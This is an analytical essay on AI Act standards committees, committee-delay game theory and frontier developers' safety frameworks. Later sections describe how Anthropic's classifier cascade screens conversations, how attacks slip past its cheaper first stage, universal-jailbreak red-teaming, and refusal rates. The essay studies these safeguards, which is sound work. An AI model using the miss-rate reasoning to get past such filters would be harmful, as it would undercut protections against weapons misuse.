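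Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 describes one. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", but this was premature because the standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. The Commission did so in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

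The draft of EN 18286 that went to enquiry in October 2025 uses "quality" to mean compliance with the law, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from ISO 9001, the general standard on quality, where the term includes what customers expect. Under the draft's meaning, a hiring program could be of low quality even if employers were very happy with it.

Most of the draft's requirements are about process. The company must document a strategy for complying with the Act, control changes to its system, supervise its suppliers, monitor the system after selling it, and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult the people whose rights the system may affect, which goes further than a typical management standard. The company sets its own measurable quality objectives. If it follows the final standard, its management processes are presumed to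 comply with the Act, but that presumption doesn't cover whether its software ranks applicants fairly.

According to the same JTC 21 draft, a company may choose a cited standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution for each of the Act's technical requirements, as long as the choice achieves compliance. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that uses a technique it developed internally after studying the risks in depth. JTC 21 also noted that the Act's requirements are written so that an assessor can apply them even where no harmonised standard exists.

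That is sensible, because a company shouldn't have to stop work on a good safeguard while a committee debates. But it demands a lot of whoever checks the company's reasoning. For the fall detector, an assessor could at least stage some falls and count how many the device misses. An equivalent test is harder to imagine for a claim that a program respects applicants' rights.

### The drafts on risk, security and accuracy

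EN 18286 took nearly a year to get from enquiry to citation. The enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment as well as the national bodies. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026), and a draft on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation, followed on 28 May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). If these two take as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite them in April or May 2027. That would leave companies about seven months before the first high-risk duties begin, which is enough if nothing goes wrong.

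The draft on risk management matters more for deciding how safe is safe enough. ETUC's newsletter reported in February 2026 that JTC 21 had finished a version with a revised scope in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) contains the enquiry text, which dates from May. DIN, the German standards body, has set a comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. It sells the draft from €173.40, which is harder for a tenants' association to afford than for Microsoft.

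This draft requires companies to establish objective criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in DIN's *AI Risk Management*. The seller of the hiring software might accept a gap of five percentage points between the rates at which its program recommends men and women for interview, while a competitor accepts ten, and both may comply.

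Requiring companies to set and record their criteria in advance still has some value, because it makes it harder for them to excuse a bad test result after seeing it. A regulator could also compare several companies' criteria and ask the most lenient company to justify its own. But JTC 21 has left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did before the committee started.

The framework begins with logging, and its second part covers accuracy and robustness. No single error rate could suit both a program that ranks applicants and one that detects falls, even though a numerical limit would seem most natural for these subjects, where people already measure how often a program is wrong. Limits are more likely to come from standards for particular products, because a committee that deals only with, say, medical devices would have a much better chance of agreeing on a figure. The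 Omnibus obliges the Commission to request further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

### Who is on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others it found in colleagues' posts or on conference pages. It identified 143 people this way, 78 of them from companies or consultancies.

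The campaign group admits that the list is incomplete, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely to appear on it than others. Consultants may be overrepresented, however, because those who sell advice on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee that writes its standards, while academics gain less from doing so. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If the true number was 200, the list is missing 57 people. The share of companies and consultancies would then be 39% if none of those people worked in business and about 68% if all of them did, rather than the reported 55%. The count therefore can't establish that business had a majority, but the Commission has conceded that industry has one.

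Some national bodies publish membership lists, which are better evidence because they don't depend on who uses LinkedIn and because the national delegations cast the votes. In Britain, more than half of the AI committee's 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The French committee also had an industry majority, and 4% of its members came from civil society.

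Membership can still mislead, since only a few people do most of the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can pay people to do this work in several countries at once. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft's staff regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on, so this did not give Microsoft three votes, but a delegation leader can press one point and let another drop. Several of these accounts come from people who watched this happen. Most of them spoke anonymously and some had lost the arguments they described, so their accounts are good evidence that such things happen, but not of how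 often.

The Commission has a serious case for including industry. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards are highly technical and should draw on industry's knowledge, and that civil society had clearly more experts in this work than in the work on other safety laws. A committee without developers might require a company to log information that its system never produces, or to run a test that nobody knows how to run. Companies also want different things. More than half of the corporate members on the list worked for European firms, in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and many such firms buy AI from large American companies. A hospital supplier that will be liable for a faulty model has good reason to want strict requirements for the model's developer.

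Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, sees some advantage in keeping technical details out of legislation, because laws would otherwise become even more complex, but she objects to letting private organisations decide about fundamental rights. That distinction seems right, although the committee can't always keep to technical questions. For example, before a company can test its software, it needs to know how to calculate the gap between two groups' interview rates, which is a technical question, and how large a gap the law should tolerate, which is not.

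The quality management dispute is the best available test of whether large companies have captured the committee. They wanted 42001 and had the people and experience to push for it, and a Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 also edited the European project. JTC 21 still wrote a different standard, built around the Act's idea of risk, which a captured committee would have been unlikely to do. But the argument delayed the work by a year, and companies that wanted to put off the high-risk duties got their wish when lawmakers postponed those duties. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that the delay was deliberate. They may be right, but a company that sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have behaved the same way.

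The missing risk levels don't settle the matter either, because consumer and digital rights groups also didn't want the committee to set them. No democratic institution has set them so far.

Outsiders can't check this, because they can't see who proposed or opposed a clause. Corporate Europe Observatory took this problem to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It complained that the standards bodies publish no minutes and need not disclose who works on the standards, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The complaint was against the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private associations.

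In her opening letter, the Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) asked the Commission how it monitors the work and requested to inspect documents. The replies apparently left questions open. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission has any legal means of requiring more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle public requests for documents (Anjinho, 2026). These are basic questions to be asking five years after the committee began. The bodies' case for confidentiality is also weakened because some of their national members publish lists of names and continue to meet.

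In October 2026, the Commission proposed rule changes that would place new transparency duties on the standards bodies, make them ensure that small firms and civil society can take part, and give the public free access to standards written for EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the changes would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

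Part of the proposal would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, under defined conditions. That could save years where a good specification already exists. But a group of companies can write one without involving trade unions or consumer organisations, and may have already built their products to match it by the time the Commission considers it.

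## Why committees stall and companies act first

JTC 21 lost more than a year to its argument over quality management, and some people close to the committee suspected companies of dragging it out on purpose. Delays that long can happen without any such plan, because two companies that both want a standard soon may still spend years waiting for each other to give way.

### Disagreeing about facts and about winners

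Suppose two developers sit on a committee that is writing a requirement to stop the misuse of language models. One uses a filter that reads every answer before the user sees it. The other has no filter but has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. If they disagree about which method stops more attacks, they can run the same attacks against both and compare the results. But testing can't settle the dispute if the second developer accepts that the filter works better and still opposes requiring one because it would have to rebuild its product while its rival changed nothing.

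*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) makes a similar distinction for standards that allow products to work together. When participants share goals and agree on what quality means, they mainly need to communicate, and a meeting may be enough. Agreement is harder when each firm prefers a design that would benefit it privately. A firm may want to protect what it has already built and sold, get to market before its rivals, or collect royalties on a patent. Firms also like to standardise the parts around their own speciality and leave the speciality itself unstandardised. A developer unusually good at building filters might therefore support a common format for reporting attacks but oppose any rule on how to build a filter.

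Conflicting interests make factual disputes harder to resolve. Farrell and Simcoe note that when performance is hard to measure, people grow more sceptical of what a firm says about its own design. AI safety is especially prone to this problem because experts don't agree on how to measure it. An engineer with a sound technical objection can sound just like a colleague who is protecting a product. Before a test, a chair could ask both sides what result would change their minds, since a member who can't name one is probably not arguing about the facts.

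### Committees, markets and a mixture of both

Economists have studied this problem mostly through compatibility standards. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee, where two firms talk before either makes an irrevocable choice, with a market, where they don't talk and each can commit to a design. The market produces a common design if one firm moves first and the other follows. But both may commit at the same time to incompatible designs.

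In Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee was slower than firms acting on their own but more likely to reach a common design, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can also commit on their own, did better than the committee alone. If talks drag on, one firm can commit to its design, which gives its rival a good reason to follow.

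The model assumes that firms benefit from choosing the same design, as disc manufacturers do, so its apparent support for developers who build filters before a committee has finished may not hold. A developer doesn't win customers by using the same filter as its rival. Acting first can protect its own users, which is valuable, but gives other developers little reason to copy it. The case for the mixture is therefore much weaker for safety standards, unless a law or a large buyer rewards companies for using a common method.

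The 1988 model also assumes that each firm knows what the other stands to gain and that the designs have no hidden differences in quality. Both assumptions affect how long firms wait.

### A waiting game with numbers

A simple game illustrates how the delay can arise. Two firms each have a design. A firm gets *W* if its own design becomes the standard and a smaller amount, *L*, if its rival's does. They can't compromise or pay each other, so the game ends when one concedes. Both discount future money at an annual rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, a payment that comes a year late loses about a tenth of its value.

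Neither firm can afford to be predictable. If a rival knew that a firm would concede on 1 March, it would simply hold out until 2 March. Suppose instead that each firm concedes at random, at a rate of *h* per year. A firm that holds out a little longer has a chance of seeing its rival concede, which would gain it *W* − *L*. But it also postpones the *L* that it could have by conceding now. It is indifferent between holding out and conceding when the expected gain equals the cost of waiting:

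*h*(*W* − *L*) = *rL*, so *h* = *rL* / (*W* − *L*)

Either firm may be the first to concede, so the first concession comes at a rate of 2*h* and the expected delay is 1/(2*h*). If *W* is 100, *L* is 80 and *r* is 0.1, then *h* is 0.4 and the delay averages 1.25 years. If the loser gets only 50, *h* falls to 0.1 and the delay averages 5 years.

Now suppose each firm earns *f* a year from its own proprietary mitigation until there is a standard. For example, a developer might charge more because customers think its filter is the best, an advantage it would lose once every filter had to pass the same test. This income offsets part of the cost of waiting, so *h* becomes (*rL* − *f*) / (*W* − *L*). The last two columns of the table compare each firm's expected payoff from the game with its expected payoff if the firms tossed a coin on the first day.

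| *L* | *f* | Concession rate *h* | Expected delay | Value of the game to each firm | Value of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.25 years | 80 | 90 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 years | 50 | 75 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.5 years | 80 | 90 |
| 80 | 8 | 0 | No end | 80 | 90 |

Each firm can expect only *L*, the payoff from conceding at once, because it is indifferent between conceding at once and waiting. On average, the losses from waiting cancel out whatever a firm might gain by winning, so both firms would do better to settle the matter with a coin toss.

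The income from the filter doesn't make the firms better off either. With an *f* of 4, each still ends up with 80 on average because the longer delay cancels out the income, and the committee's standard takes twice as long. With an *f* of 8, holding out forever is worth 80, the same as conceding, and neither firm concedes, though both would still prefer a coin toss.

This effect depends on the income ending when the standard is adopted. If customers would pay just as much for the filter afterwards, the firm has no extra reason to wait. A developer that saves 4 a year in testing costs until there is a standard has the same incentive to wait as one that earns 4 a year from its filter. Savings may be the more common incentive with safety standards, which often impose costs.

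Real committees differ from the game in ways that can make them faster. Members can trade a concession on one clause for support on another, a chair can declare consensus despite the last objections, and people who will meet again on the next committee may not want a reputation for obstruction. One firm may also be so dominant that its rival concedes at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have been this dominant in computers, and AT&T in American telecommunications.

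Other omissions make the game too optimistic. Both firms in the game would rather have either design than no standard, but a real developer may prefer that the committee never finish. Such a developer isn't waiting for a rival to concede, and it would refuse the coin toss too. The game also leaves out everyone who might be harmed during the delay. The numbers therefore can't be used to predict how long an AI committee will take, but they show that a private measure can prolong a deadlock even if the company didn't intend it to.

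### How commercial interest slowed internet standards

The best evidence for part of this account comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the internet. Its members in the 1980s were mostly academic and government researchers. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) used this change to test whether commercial interests slow a committee down.

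He measured commercial interest with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list whose email addresses ended in .com or .net. He calculated it over the year before each draft was submitted, then counted the days between the draft's first and last versions. His data covered drafts submitted from 1993 to 2003.

A simple comparison could mislead, because the subjects that attract companies may also be technically difficult. To deal with this, Simcoe used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes for information or as experiments, without endorsing them. These go through the same steps as a standard, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. A difficult subject or a slow chair should delay both types of document, while a fight over whose technology wins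 should delay only the standards.

In the main analysis, Simcoe compared 773 standards with a control group of 393 other documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control group. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which works out at nearly eight months for a typical standard, a large effect given that the average standard took 774 days. The effect was strongest where companies were introducing new products, such as applications, and weaker for the older parts of the network that everyone already relied on.

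Some conflicts were easy to recognise. Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals for instant messaging while fighting over that market, and Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation took about five months longer in the main comparison. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with. A large company can give way in one working group in return for support in another, but an academic who works on a single standard can't. The explanation is plausible, but he didn't observe the bargaining, and the result was weaker when he compared documents within the same working group.

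The size of the main effect also depends on the method. It fell to 5.4 days per percentage point when he compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors moving contested drafts out of the standards process. Without a control group, it was 4.2 days. All these estimates point in the same direction, which makes the basic finding fairly convincing. A second measure of conflict, based on patents held by the authors' organisations, showed no clear effect in the main comparison.

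Multiplying 7.8 days by the share of companies on JTC 21 would be a mistake because the IETF writes compatibility standards, has individual participants instead of national delegations, and lets the chair of a working group decide whether there is a "rough consensus". Simcoe's results support the part of the waiting game about the gap between winning and losing. He didn't test whether companies hold out longer when they earn income from a private measure, so the effect of that income, *f*, remains a prediction.

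He also didn't show that the extra months were wasted. In his theoretical model, some delay is useful because proposals improve while the committee works. In earlier drafts of his paper, he reported that other documents cited the slower standards more often, which might mean that those standards were better. But a standard's importance could explain both the delay and the citations, so he didn't treat this as proof.

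### Would faster rules give worse standards?

Tossing a coin on the first day would avoid the delay, but it would pick the worse design half the time. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) examines this trade-off using a version of the waiting game in which the designs differ in quality and each firm knows only the quality of its own. Both firms receive more if the winning design is good, but the firm whose design wins receives the larger share.

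A firm with an excellent design has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. A firm with a poor one gives up sooner, partly because it would often be better off with its rival's design. The better design therefore wins, but the committee has to wait to find out which one it is. The wait gets longer as the gap between what winners and losers get widens.

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral chair who can't judge the designs but can end the contest at any time by picking one at random. The chair should wait as long as the average quality of the designs that could still be in the contest is more than *W*/*L* times the quality of the worst of them. With *W* at 100, the average has to be more than 1.25 times the worst if *L* is 80, and more than twice the worst if *L* is 50.

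Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and *r* is again 0.1. With *L* at 80, the formulas imply that the chair should wait about 18 months, by which time any firm with a design below 67 will have conceded. Eight contests in nine will have ended by then without the chair's help. With *L* at 50, the chair should step in after about 14 months, although only designs below 33 will have dropped out and four contests in nine will still be open. The chair knows less in the second case, but the harm from further delay would outweigh the benefit of more information.

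A neutral member with a casting vote could end the contest without a coin toss. So could a large customer that chose a design, or a government that set a deadline after which it would decide. The European Commission could in theory have set such a deadline for the AI Act, using its common specifications, but lawmakers postponed the Act's duties instead. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that a formal rule of choosing at random could encourage firms to submit poor proposals, since even a bad one would have a chance.

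A committee can also reduce the gap between winning and losing, for example by requiring the winner to license its patents cheaply. In the simple waiting game, raising *L* from 50 to 80 cuts the expected delay from 5 years to 1.25. In Farrell and Simcoe's version, a smaller gap shortens the delay and the better design still wins. The smaller gap can even give firms more reason to improve their proposals, because the winner gets its reward sooner.

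Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, lists starting early among the ways to reduce delay. Companies have less to protect before they have built anything. But they also have less reason to contribute, and in *Four Paths to Compatibility* Farrell and Simcoe note that early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories. An early AI committee also lacks facts. Roberts and Ziosi advise standards bodies to concentrate on problems that experts already understand fairly well, but by then developers will have filters they don't want to rebuild. A committee might do best to agree early on how to count attacks and test filters, before anyone knows whose filter will do well, and set the threshold later.

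A more serious problem for safety is that the firm with the best design may not hold out longest. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that a long contest favors the firm most willing to wait, which in their model depends only on the quality of its design. In practice, large firms may be in less of a hurry whatever the quality of their designs. A filter that stops more attacks may also block more harmless requests and annoy more customers, so its owner might gain less from making it the standard than a rival with a weaker filter would. A long contest could then end with the worse filter as the standard. The argument that slow committees at least produce good standards is therefore weaker for safety than for compatibility.

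### When a voluntary measure stops a campaign for a law

People outside the industry can campaign for a law instead of waiting for a committee, and companies can try to make the campaign unnecessary. Suppose a law requiring effective filters would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30 in money and time. If the campaign is certain to succeed, the public ends up with 70. Now suppose the companies introduce a voluntary measure worth 70. The public has no reason to campaign, because it would spend 30 to gain another 30, and it is no worse off than if it had campaigned for the law. If the measure costs the companies less than the law would have, they are better off too.

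This is the best case for pre-emption, and it depends on the threat of a campaign. If campaigning cost 80, a measure worth 20 would be enough to prevent it. If it cost more than 100, the public would never campaign, and the companies would not need to act. Voluntary measures should therefore be strongest where outsiders are well organised and have a realistic chance of getting a law. A company that does more than it needs to prevent a campaign must have another reason, such as its reputation or the beliefs of its staff.

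Even in the best case, the public is "no worse off" only as a whole, because the people who pay for a campaign are often not the people it protects. If a trade union would have paid for the campaign and hospital patients would have benefited, the voluntary measure saves the union 30 and leaves the patients 30 worse off.

The calculation also depends on the public knowing what the measure is worth. If people believe the filters are worth 70 when they are really worth 20, they won't campaign, and they will end up with 20 instead of the 70 that a campaign would have left them. This can happen even when the companies are honest, because their engineers may trust a filter whose tests missed a weakness that attackers will find later. By the time the public discovers the mistake, a campaign may also cost more, because other companies will have built products around the weak filters and will defend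 them.

Outsiders could protect themselves by being more suspicious. If they think a measure is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, they will value it at 45 and campaign for the law. But then a company with a good filter gets no credit for it, and the public spends 30 on an unnecessary campaign. Such a company has a reason to let an independent tester examine its filter, while a company with a poor one has a reason to refuse. A refusal would therefore be some evidence that the filter is poor, but not proof, since an honest company may also worry that details of its filter will leak to attackers.

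When a company acts first, whether the public gains or loses therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can judge the company's safety measure. That requires a common way to test it, which is one of the things the committee was supposed to provide.

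## The safety measures AI developers set for themselves

Outsiders judging a developer's safety measures usually start with its frontier safety framework, which is its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed by the end of that year, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, twelve companies' policies include rules on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

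### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI identified which model abilities could lead to such harm and set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach Critical is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help.

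Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it. They set warning levels for these tests in advance and can follow up with slower work, such as trials with human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, based on all the evidence and not just the test scores.

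A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. Under this framework, the developer in the earlier examples could set its pass mark at one successful attack in a thousand, and a rival could set its own at one in a hundred.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies less on fixed tests and more on written argument. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, what protections they have, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

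Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that its assessments include explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policy changes, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a model goes into wide use. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest revision but found its new section on governance thin.

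| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities |
| Thresholds | Four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | High and Critical in three fields | Critical Capability Levels and, in some fields, Tracked Capability Levels |
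| Tests | The company chooses the evidence and argues from it | Automated tests with preset warning marks, then deeper studies if needed | Early-warning tests within a wider assessment |
| What a threshold triggers | Plans that differ by threshold; a duty to delay only in some competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Mitigation plans, and a safety case before wide release |
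| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | An internal governance body |
| Outside check | Compulsory for some reports on the most capable models; a yearly review of procedure | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and good testers are available | "Where required or appropriate" |
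| Changing the policy | The board approves, after consulting the trust; the company publishes each change | OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant | The company revises it as it identifies new risks |

None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision. Anthropic comes closest to an outside check, because its reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and can publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. But its policy requires a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust judge whether a report meets those conditions. The trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, may also ask for a review at other times.

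Another weakness is that the reviewers' objections may arrive when the model is already in use. Anthropic gives them its report up to a week after the board receives it and asks for their comments within 30 days. The company hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

### Thresholds that sound alike

The frameworks are similar, but companies define their thresholds differently. Comparing companies by which thresholds their models have crossed is therefore unreliable, even when two companies address the same risk.

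OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and their lower thresholds are similar. OpenAI's, called High, covers a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's covers significant help for people with similar training, but the help must extend to deploying the weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped only with the steps before deployment could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

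The higher thresholds differ more. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or new one from start to finish without human intervention. A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it, instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists, to make a new weapon that could do as much harm as Covid-19. A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated agent by itself would be Critical under OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't cross Anthropic's higher threshold because the weapon isn't new.

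The companies even chose different numbers for research by AI. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether AI has cut the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months in a row. One of Anthropic's tests is whether progress has doubled, compared both with its fastest earlier pace and with what it would expect without much help from AI. If AI tools tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would probably have to conclude that it had crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would still be well short of its own on this measure.

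One company's threshold may also have no counterpart at another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so hacking ability would not have put an identical model over any threshold there, though Anthropic could still have restricted the model for that reason.

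OpenAI can still release a model rated "Critical." Two days later, after strengthening its protections, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. In November it released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected security customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

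Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than anything in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI itself writes the standard the safeguards must meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, objected that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was still rewriting the framework when Astra came close.

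OpenAI slowed Astra's development, somewhat to its own disadvantage, so the framework had an effect. But the company was deciding what would be safe enough when its product was already nearly finished and very valuable. A company that had written down the requirement two years earlier would have found it harder to choose one its product could meet.

### How Anthropic's classifiers screen a conversation

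Anthropic's policy requires it to keep classifiers against weapons misuse on models that could help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, and here it is used as a filter.

The original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), begins with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. Researchers use the list to generate large numbers of artificial examples and train the classifiers on them. They add many harmless questions and answers, since a classifier trained mostly on dangerous chemistry might block a student's homework questions. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

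That system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked what the user wrote, including any attempts to trick the output classifier. The output classifier checked the answer as the model produced it, so it could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Anthropic planned two slower layers behind them: programs that examine conversations in more depth afterwards, and a team that retrains the classifiers when someone finds a new way to get past them. The company switched on the wider set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

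*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer version. The earlier system's output classifier checked each answer without its question, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The new "exchange classifier" checks the two together. The new version also uses linear probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity. They need little extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway.

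Running an exchange classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so a classifier that needs less screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Perez and Sharma report that their improvements together cut computation to one fortieth of what their baseline exchange classifier used. For example, if the first classifier used 1% as much computation as the second and passed on 1.5% of exchanges, the average computation per exchange would be 0.01 + 0.015 = 0.025, or one fortieth, of what the second would use on its own.

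This saving lets more attacks through, because an attack that gets past the first screen never reaches the better classifier. In an invented example, the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those that reach it, so the system misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. The second classifier would miss only 5% if it ran on everything. The designers can set the first screen to flag more inputs and so catch more attacks, but the second classifier then runs more often, which reduces the saving.

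### What the results mean and who can repeat them

Anthropic's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. The search makes sense because anyone can copy such a method once it is online. The testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the new system to answer eight target questions. Perez and Sharma report that no attack obtained answers to all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

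This result is strong but narrow. An attack that fully answered seven of the eight questions would not count as a success, though a real attacker might need only one answer. The 1,700-hour total is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, so ten determined people could match it in about a month. The result is still more informative than random tests that found no failures would be.

The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of needless refusals should be lower. These are a minor nuisance for most customers, but biologists may encounter them far more often.

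The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can say whether Astra's protections are better or worse than Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted refused requests, while Anthropic counted methods that got answers to eight questions about a different danger. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the requests were and how useful the answers would have been.

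Outsiders can reproduce some of this work. Engineers elsewhere could build a similar cascade from the published description, and other companies have adopted classifiers against biological weapons. Anyone can test the public product, and Anthropic's bounty programmes pay people for finding jailbreaks. But only Anthropic can measure refusals across its own traffic. Outsiders would also need an unprotected model to check whether an answer is as detailed as that model's, and Anthropic has good reason not to release one.

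The company's policy promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones. An outsider can't verify that promise without access to the old system, the old attacks and the new system.

A public laboratory could avoid much of this by testing the filters itself, as NIST does with face-recognition programs. It could attack each developer's filter under the same conditions, for the same number of hours, and publish the results without revealing the filter's rules. It would need skilled attackers, protected access to the models and an agreed definition of a successful attack, which a standards committee should write.

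### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company's safeguards are only as dependable as its promise to keep using them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk at an acceptable level. If the protections weren't ready, the company would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

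Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed one, but the thresholds turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but by the time one ends, the company has a more powerful model. The American government had also done little, and it looked impossible for one company to provide some of the protections that future models might need. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

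Anthropic's main argument is that if the careful developers pause and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their influence and their ability to study advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet. It could have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

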